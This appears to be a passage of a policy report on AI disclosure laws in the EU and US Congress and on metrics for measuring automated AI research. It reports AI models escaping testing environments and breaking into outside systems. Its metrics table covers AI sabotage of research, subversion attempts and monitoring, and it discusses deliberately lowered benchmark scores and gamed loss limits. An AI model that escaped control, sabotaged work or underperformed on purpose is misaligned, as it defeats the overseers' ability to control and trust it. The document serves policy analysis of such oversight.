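Lawyers doubt that the act covers the incidents, because both occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might nonetheless have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission might also avoid the exemption by using the guidelines, which treat everything a company develops from the same main training run as a single model, before and after release. If an escaped agent was a new version of a model already on the market, the Commission could argue that the company was testing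 a released product and still had to manage its risks. The argument would be much weaker for a model from a new main training run.

The Hugging Face attack also showed that confidential reports do little to inform people outside the regulator. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Yet Euractiv reported in a headline that OpenAI had notified the EU under the act. Both accounts could be accurate if the notice came after the blog post, or if the AI Office received it and did not tell legislators.

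The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's new powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an open letter described by Uuk, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to verify claims about compute and test results. Companies' notices omit AI research automation, but the AI Office has at least started to follow it, since it briefed an advisory forum on the subject in November.

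### Objections over burden and secrecy

Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Google signed but warned that slow approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause because the EU had not finished the technical standards that companies would need. The US mission to the EU lobbied against the draft Code.

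The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models. Virkkunen argued that the guidelines would give companies legal certainty and so help them "to innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Commission also promised to work informally with companies during training and treat adherence to the Code as a reason to reduce a fine. It did give way on the high-risk rules, where the complaint about missing standards was strongest.

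Filing the notice takes very little work for a company that has already planned its training run. The framework, the evaluations and the Model Report take far more, but frontier developers already do much of that work for their own safety policies and for SB 53. The complaint is more justified for a company well behind the frontier whose model passes 10^25 operations.

On trade secrets, the Commission points to Article 78 of the act, which requires officials to protect confidential business information. That requirement won't stop a spy. The AI Office holds frameworks and forecasts from several direct competitors, so a single breach could reveal all their plans. A notice giving only a compute figure would be far less useful to a thief than a forecast explaining when and why a company expects its next jump in ability. The AI Office could reduce this risk by keeping the forecasts on a separate,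 better-protected system.

The Code's drafters had a different objection, that the threshold will soon cover too many companies. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or make it quick and easy for a company to show that its model is not at the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be simplest, but the Commission would then get no automatic notice of some frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less compute than that, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A quick exemption for weaker models would spare smaller companies and still give the Commission notice of those frontier models.

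## Bills before the US Congress in 2026, and whether disclosure is enough

No federal law requires American developers to tell the US government before they train a powerful model, although they must tell the European Commission if the model is for the EU market. In 2026 members of Congress put forward four bills that would create other federal disclosure duties. Only one would expressly require a report when a model becomes able to automate AI research. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

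| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Senate transparency bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Obernolte and Trahan | Moran | Beyer, Jacobs and Lawler | Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford |
| **Trigger** | Deployment, an incident, or the end of each quarter | A dangerous behavior or capability, including AI research automation | Commercial deployment, with later updates | Applies to certain AI companies |
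| **Recipient** | The public and the Commerce Department | Commerce, then ten congressional leaders | The public and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The public |
| **Confidential part** | Incident reports and summaries of internal use | Everything | Sensitive data and security details | Not specified in the announcement |
| **Enforcer** | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce | FTC | FTC |
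| **Stage** | Introduced July 23, sent to two House committees | Sent to a House committee June 25 | Sent to a House committee March 26 | Announced September 24 |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of the four bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and much of its definition of catastrophic risk, then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

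The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model and to tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and send the department a confidential summary of the risks from its internal models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed assessor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which supports the bill, the auditor checks that a company followed its framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether its safety practices are adequate.

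The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It would require companies to submit a summary of "an assessment" of internal use at least every three months, unless Commerce agrees to a different schedule. This seems to mean that companies must carry out an assessment, which SB 53 leaves to each company's framework. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-ins if the models involved were above the compute threshold. Fines of up to $1 million would accumulate daily, so a company that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

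The hypothetical company's model reached its new capability on March 3 and was released on September 15. If the company were in the top group, its assessor would have to report at least every six months, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving each report. If one report arrived on January 15, the next would be due by July 15, and the public could read the redacted copy by August 14, about a month before the release. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would have given the public 26 weeks' notice. The assessor would also have to alert Commerce within seven days of deciding that a new capability had undermined an earlier finding, but the company would not have to publish that alert.

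The company could redact trade secrets from the August report, perhaps including any sign that the new model existed. It could also postpone its public report on a model deployed under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department got the report on time. SB 53 has no such exception. The public could therefore learn less under the federal bill than under SB 53 about models that go first to the trusted partners in Trump's 2026 order.

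The bill lets Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Commerce therefore could not bring efficient models like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases under the act, however capable they became.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House also referred it to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

### A duty to report automated research

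Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much shorter bill in June. He wanted the government to have the information it needs to act quickly when something goes wrong with a highly capable system, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also require developers to report certain capabilities within seven days, even if no harm had occurred.

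One of them comes closer to a legal test of progress toward AGI than anything in the three state laws. The developer must report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" work on advanced AI systems. That work includes research, engineering and evaluation, and the bill mentions progress that could "significantly compress timelines" for more capable systems. The requirement applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious.

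The words "when unprompted" could defeat the provision's purpose. Researchers normally give an AI agent an instruction, such as to find a faster training method, and then let it work alone. Read literally, the bill would not cover a model that did all of a company's research when told to. Moran may have meant to exclude abilities that appear only in contrived tests, but the bill's trigger for deceptive behavior has a separate, carefully worded exception for such tests, so a court might conclude that "unprompted" means something else. Deleting the phrase would be the simplest fix.

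"Materially accelerate," by contrast, could cover too much. A coding assistant that saves each engineer an hour a day arguably accelerates AI research materially. If every frontier developer filed a report on that basis in the first week, Commerce would learn very little. The bill does require supplemental reports as new material information emerges, and Commerce can add triggers by regulation. For example, it could require a new report each time AI systems took over a larger share of a company's research, although someone would have to work out how to measure that share.

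Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, Commerce would choose "capability or other thresholds", giving particular weight to whether a model can do the things that developers must report. The bill sets no fixed compute threshold, so an efficient model could qualify. Commerce would not have seen most unreleased models when it wrote the thresholds, so the first version would depend heavily on what developers told it.

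The hypothetical company would have to report its March 3 discovery by March 10. Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 30 days of receiving the report, or within 48 hours if the risk was imminent. These are both parties' leaders in each chamber and six committee chairs, but not the committees' senior minority members. The public would not see the reports, because the bill exempts them from freedom of information laws.

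The bill also bars any government from using the reports to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Nobody could use them as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer. These protections would encourage frank reports, as similar promises do for pilots who report near misses. But a report that a company had automated its research would be most useful as a reason for new rules. Officials could still act on it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and would probably rely on that broad exception.

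Commerce could subpoena a company's records and fine it up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Moran was the bill's only sponsor when LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Public disclosure through the FTC

Two other bills rely on the FTC, which protects consumers and enforces competition law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Mike Lawler introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March. They were concerned that the public generally can't find out what data a model was trained on or how its developer tested it, according to *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

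The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give the FTC a year to write rules covering the sources and composition of training data, benchmark results, known limitations, and the computing power used to train and run each model. It is the only one of the three House bills that expressly requires information about compute. If companies published compute figures alongside benchmark results, outsiders could see how much ability a model gained per computing operation, which the EU's notices do not show. The FTC would decide which details to make public.

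Redaction is permitted only for security, public safety or compliance with federal law, not to protect trade secrets, which the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both protect. The lack of a trade-secret exemption would make the disclosures more informative but also give companies more reason to fight the rules.

The bill covers only models that a company provides to others, so it would not require disclosure about models kept in-house. The hypothetical company could wait until just before its September release to disclose its model. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on March 26.

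Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, announced their bill six months later. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Walter (2026), in *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation*, reported that the disclosures would cover user data, safeguards and risks. These subjects matter to people who use AI products, but they don't include how fast models are improving.

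In an earlier letter released by the Office of Sen. Britt, the same senators called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison suits products on sale, but a nutrition label doesn't cover what the manufacturer is still developing. The senators also wanted companies to keep disclosing security and safety developments after release, which would at least keep the cards up to date.

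### What states would lose

Congress can preempt state laws, which stops states from enforcing them. Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt to do so was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

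The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower in subject but has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of these areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks, including a model's capabilities and training when they are relevant to those risks
- outside audits and evaluations of how developers handle the risks
- reports to government about safety incidents

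That describes most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Their attorneys general could also receive the confidential reports and sue under the federal act.

The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would override state laws already in force. If "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones, states would lose most of their disclosure laws on the day the bill took effect. Yet developers would have a year before they had to publish federal frameworks, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports and summaries of internal use. In the meantime, companies might not have to disclose any of these documents to anyone. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state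 duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

The FRONTIER Act would block the November recommendation from Newsom's office on transparency about automated AI research if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. The bill does not expressly block the office's recommended cap on using AI to build more powerful AI, because a cap is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A company could still argue that the cap conflicted with the federal scheme. California might therefore be free to limit automated research but not to require companies to disclose how much of it they do.

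SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive in part, since they concern what employees report rather than what developers disclose. The federal bill has no such protections.

The sponsors argue that companies need one rule for the whole country. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. So far there are three state laws, with the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and where their deadlines differ, a frontier developer can meet the strictest one. The sponsors' argument will become stronger if California adopts its November recommendations and other states choose different ones.

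Several sponsors of the transparency bills want to protect state laws. Schatz and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to reverse Trump's moratorium on state AI laws, with Coons cosponsoring it and Beyer and Jacobs backing the House version, according to Murphy's office. Beyer's transparency bill contains no preemption clause. Congress could therefore set a federal minimum for disclosure and let states require more, though developers would have to duplicate some paperwork.

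On disclosure alone, the FRONTIER Act would probably leave people outside Illinois and New York better off, and perhaps people in those states too. It offers better incident reports and outside assessment of internal models. The greater loss would be the states' ability to revise their disclosure rules. New York's AI office can consider new reporting requirements without waiting for legislators, and the three states acted while Congress was still circulating drafts. If a future administration enforced the federal act weakly, states could sue over its existing duties but could not add new ones.

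### Binding rules and the power to block a model

Even excellent disclosure may leave a dangerous model in use, because a company can publish an accurate report and follow a weak framework exactly while continuing to use the model. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies made this objection in a September 16 letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI 2026). The coalition argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. It wanted the government to set those standards, independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and public deployment, and states to keep the right to go further. ARI has also proposed its own disclosure requirements for automated research.

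Some companies had moved in the same direction. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that would legally require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, and forbid them to lie about whether they were complying. Anthropic wanted light, flexible requirements, and under its proposal officials would not decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory requirements in September 2026, two months after its models had broken into outside systems.

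A developer has an honest reason to want this, because competitors may take its customers if it delays a model to make it safer, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. It also has a selfish reason, because a company with a large safety staff can meet requirements that would overwhelm a smaller rival. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds reduce this advantage over smaller rivals by applying the most demanding duties only to very large companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, stressed this in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying the bill focused on a handful of companies and not on startups.

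A "binding" law can hold a company to the framework it wrote itself, as SB 53 does, or to standards written by officials, as the coalition wanted. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, since Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensed assessor would recommend corrections. The bill does not itself fine a company for rejecting a correction, though Commerce could write regulations that make some corrections mandatory.

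The bill would let the secretary of commerce directly suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days with renewals. Companies could seek a hearing and then go to court. A violation could bring a fine of $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison if it was willful.

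The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to congressional committees within three days. This would make the kind of informal control that the Trump administration exercised over releases in 2026 more open. But officials could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as export policy.

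Senate negotiators have considered going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described talks led by John Thune, the majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

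Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would be a useful form of disclosure because officials could ask for evidence instead of waiting for whatever the company chose to assess. However, a power to block releases does not cover a model that the company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover those models, but only if the secretary knows they exist and the danger is imminent.

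*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their AI bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, and that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits could give disclosure more force without requiring officials to write safety standards, since a published report can help a victim prove what a company knew, though Moran's bill would keep its reports out of such cases.

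Supporters of disclosure-only laws reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* makes this argument, and Ball has long doubted that officials could design them. A bad standard could lock in an outdated test or legally protect a company whose dangerous model passes it. TechNet, a leading industry group, supports federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

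This is a good reason to begin with disclosure and to be modest about technical standards, but it does little to justify denying the government any power to act on what it learns. An official can recognize that a model has repeatedly escaped its testing environment without knowing the best way to train a safer one. The power to block a model also depends on disclosure, because the government can't suspend a model it doesn't know about. People who want binding rules therefore have at least as strong a reason to support early reports as people who don't.

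### Vague definitions and a political enforcer

All of these schemes depend on terms that someone must interpret. Beyer's bill covers a company if its model shows "high levels of performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk" to security, consumer protection, civil rights or several other interests. Almost any good chatbot could fit, since it can give financial advice or screen job applicants. To count as a foundation model under the bill, a model generally needs at least a billion parameters. Training a model that size on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/800 of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A small company might not know whether the rules applied to it until the FTC sent the 14 days' notice that the bill requires before enforcement.

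The FRONTIER Act has a vague standard at its center. A licensed assessor must judge whether a company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion,

so the model would pass on a simple calculation. Many people would consider that chance of disaster intolerable. Another assessor might count deaths differently or doubt the company's forecast of benefits, and fail the same model. Commerce could narrow the disagreement by regulation, or Congress could set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

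Some problems are drafting errors. The FRONTIER Act text on Trahan's website gives the compute threshold as 10 × 26, or 260 operations, where it must mean 10^26. Beyer's bill lets the FTC update a number of "monthly output instances", but the relevant clause no longer contains that number. A committee could easily fix both errors. The phrase "materially accelerate" would be harder to fix, because experts disagree about how to measure acceleration.

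Vague terms matter more when companies distrust the enforcer. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but might also be wary of the agency's rulemaking, especially amid criticism that it had become politicized. The FTC's chairman now also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. An administration could use a broad definition to pursue a company it disliked over a minor omission, or write lenient rules for one it favored.

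Beyer's bill provides some protection, since the FTC would have to propose its rules publicly and consider comments. The FRONTIER Act divides enforcement among more people by letting state attorneys general sue. But if the US attorney general brings a case over the same violations, the state's case stops and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration could therefore protect a favored company by suing it first and settling cheaply. Requiring a judge to hear from the states before approving any such settlement would make that harder.

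## Reporting how far AI research has been automated

Moran's bill would require developers to report a model that can "materially accelerate" AI research, but it doesn't specify how to measure acceleration. Researchers and companies proposed several measures during 2026. Most track AI research automation, the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI systems do instead of people.

### Why automation and not AGI

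Nobody has an accepted test for AGI, but a company can count the experiments its AI agents run and check how its researchers spend their time. Automating AI research may also affect how soon AGI arrives, because it could set off an intelligence explosion.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a big advantage over competitors. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

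They also estimated how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one benchmark, AI agents generated about 5 × 10^5 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about 20 million researchers, if AI matched human experts and cost no more to run than it does now. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

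Automation is an imperfect stand-in for AGI. A system could do all of a company's AI research and still fail some of the ordinary tasks in Legg's proposed test, while a system that passed the test might be only a mediocre researcher and would barely affect a report on automation. Toner and colleagues found that existing data, including benchmarks, were not enough to measure or forecast automation, and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

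### The proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics and rates how feasible each one is and how sensitive its results would be for a company.

| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating a published paper | High | Low |
| Human and AI comparison trials | Results for people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
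| Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies to deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | High | Low |
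| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced work, and when staff found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
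| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute shares | Compute used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| AI permissions | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

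Companies already run and publish evaluations of how well their models do AI research, so reporting the results would take little extra work. The results can also give early warning, because a model can do research before a company relies on it. But real research has much vaguer goals than a benchmark task and can take months. Answers may also leak into the training data, and scores depend on how the test is set up. Companies now have reason to omit weak results, because high scores attract customers and staff. If a high score could bring regulation, a company might instead use a poor setup to lower its model's score.

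A comparison trial gives the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the people add nothing to what the AI achieves alone, the company could probably automate those tasks. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants. The choice of tasks can also decide the result. AI working alone compares better with teams that include people on short, well-defined tasks than on long, vague projects, so a company could make itself look less automated by choosing long, vague projects for the trial.

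Staff surveys cost little, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. They may also stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. In May, the nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier models, reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in assessing the risk from automated research. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

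Headcount is easy to get from personnel records, but it could be dangerously reassuring. Until automation is complete, researchers may become more valuable as it advances, because the work still left to them limits the pace of research. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needed almost nobody.

How a company divides its compute is a more direct measure of automation. If the company uses more compute for internal AI agents relative to serving customers, its AI systems are probably doing more research. But better software can do the same work with less compute, so this share could fall even as automation increases. Companies would also have to agree on how to classify each use of compute, and they guard these figures closely because they reveal strategy.

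The capital share is simpler, but prices can distort it. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half, the same compute costs $12 billion, and the share rises to about 86% with no change in who does the research.

Disclosing what AI agents are permitted to do would show, for example, whether an agent can start a large training run without human approval. Companies using agents have already had to make these decisions, so the main work is writing them down. However, the written rules may not match practice, since a rule requiring human approval can be met by someone who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them.

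Having to report defects and subversion attempts gives companies a reason to monitor less, because a company that builds better monitoring will find more incidents and appear worse than one that barely checks. A regulator would therefore need to know how hard each company had searched, and could use the red-teaming results to help judge this.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. For instance, growing AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising. They acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation only after it has happened, and that companies might understate it for fear of government intervention.

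### What companies have published

Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the level "AI leads", AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results (definition quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The 26% therefore includes much work that still takes some of a person's time. AI had reached at least the lower level, "AI collaborates", on more than 90% of Anthropic's R&D work.

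In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. OpenAI reported task success rates and how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Google said it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. Each company chose its own measures, so outsiders can't rank the companies by how far they have automated AI research.

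A share of the work also says little about speed. Suppose AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. By a rule of computing called Amdahl's law, research would then go 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast:

- at 26%, 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times
- at 90%, 10 times
- at 98%, 50 times
- at 99%, 100 times

One percentage point near full automation matters far more than the first 25. A government watching the automated share of research rise from 98% to 99% might see nothing unusual, even though the maximum speed of research had doubled. Real research is more complicated, because AI also speeds up the work that people still do, and people have to check its work.

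Code counts are even less reliable. One reader of a post by METR researcher Kwa said AI coding had let a team test product ideas faster, but the team still found good ones about as often as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If staff responded by reviewing less, the company's code figures would look better.

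Researchers disagree widely about how much a given gain in productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold speedup in labor and argues that a speedup of about 5-fold would be enough. If Redwood is right, a company using Anthropic's conversion could report that it was far from doubling its pace when it had already done so.

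### Whether progress has sped up

An alternative is to measure the pace of progress directly. METR staff did this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, using the company's capability index, a version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

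With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up from a low base on these tests, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time companies began relying more on reinforcement learning.

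METR's conclusion is useful to the public, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that it might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but "about twice as fast" would have told readers more.

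The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for automated research at the point where two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, happen in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

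### Kaplan on prediction error

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

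Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarizes three drawbacks he finds in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company can change the number by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. And a cap on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

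The figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If a law had required companies to report only loss, their reports would have left out much of the progress in reasoning models.

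Developers could deliberately game a limit on a model's loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would spot a trick this blatant but might miss a subtler one, and an unusual training method could have an innocent purpose. The paper still supports a limit on loss as a start, provided that a competent third party checks it.

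Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining measures seems right for a reporting law too, since a trick that lowers one number may leave the others unchanged. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI. The companies calculate loss with their own code, so for now outsiders can compare the trends but not the values.

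### Returns to research effort

Even a perfect measure of automation would not show whether full automation leads to an intelligence explosion. That depends largely on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, a balance economists describe with a number called the returns to research effort, r.

Let A be software efficiency, which rises as better methods get more out of the same computers, and let E be the amount of research labor. A standard model of innovation gives

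dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is how fast efficiency is rising. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as software improves. A larger λ means that extra researchers add more and duplicate each other's work less. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting for E and dividing by A gives the percentage rate of progress:

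pace ∝ A^(λ−β) = A^(β(r−1)), where r = λ ÷ β.

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, the pace gradually slows.

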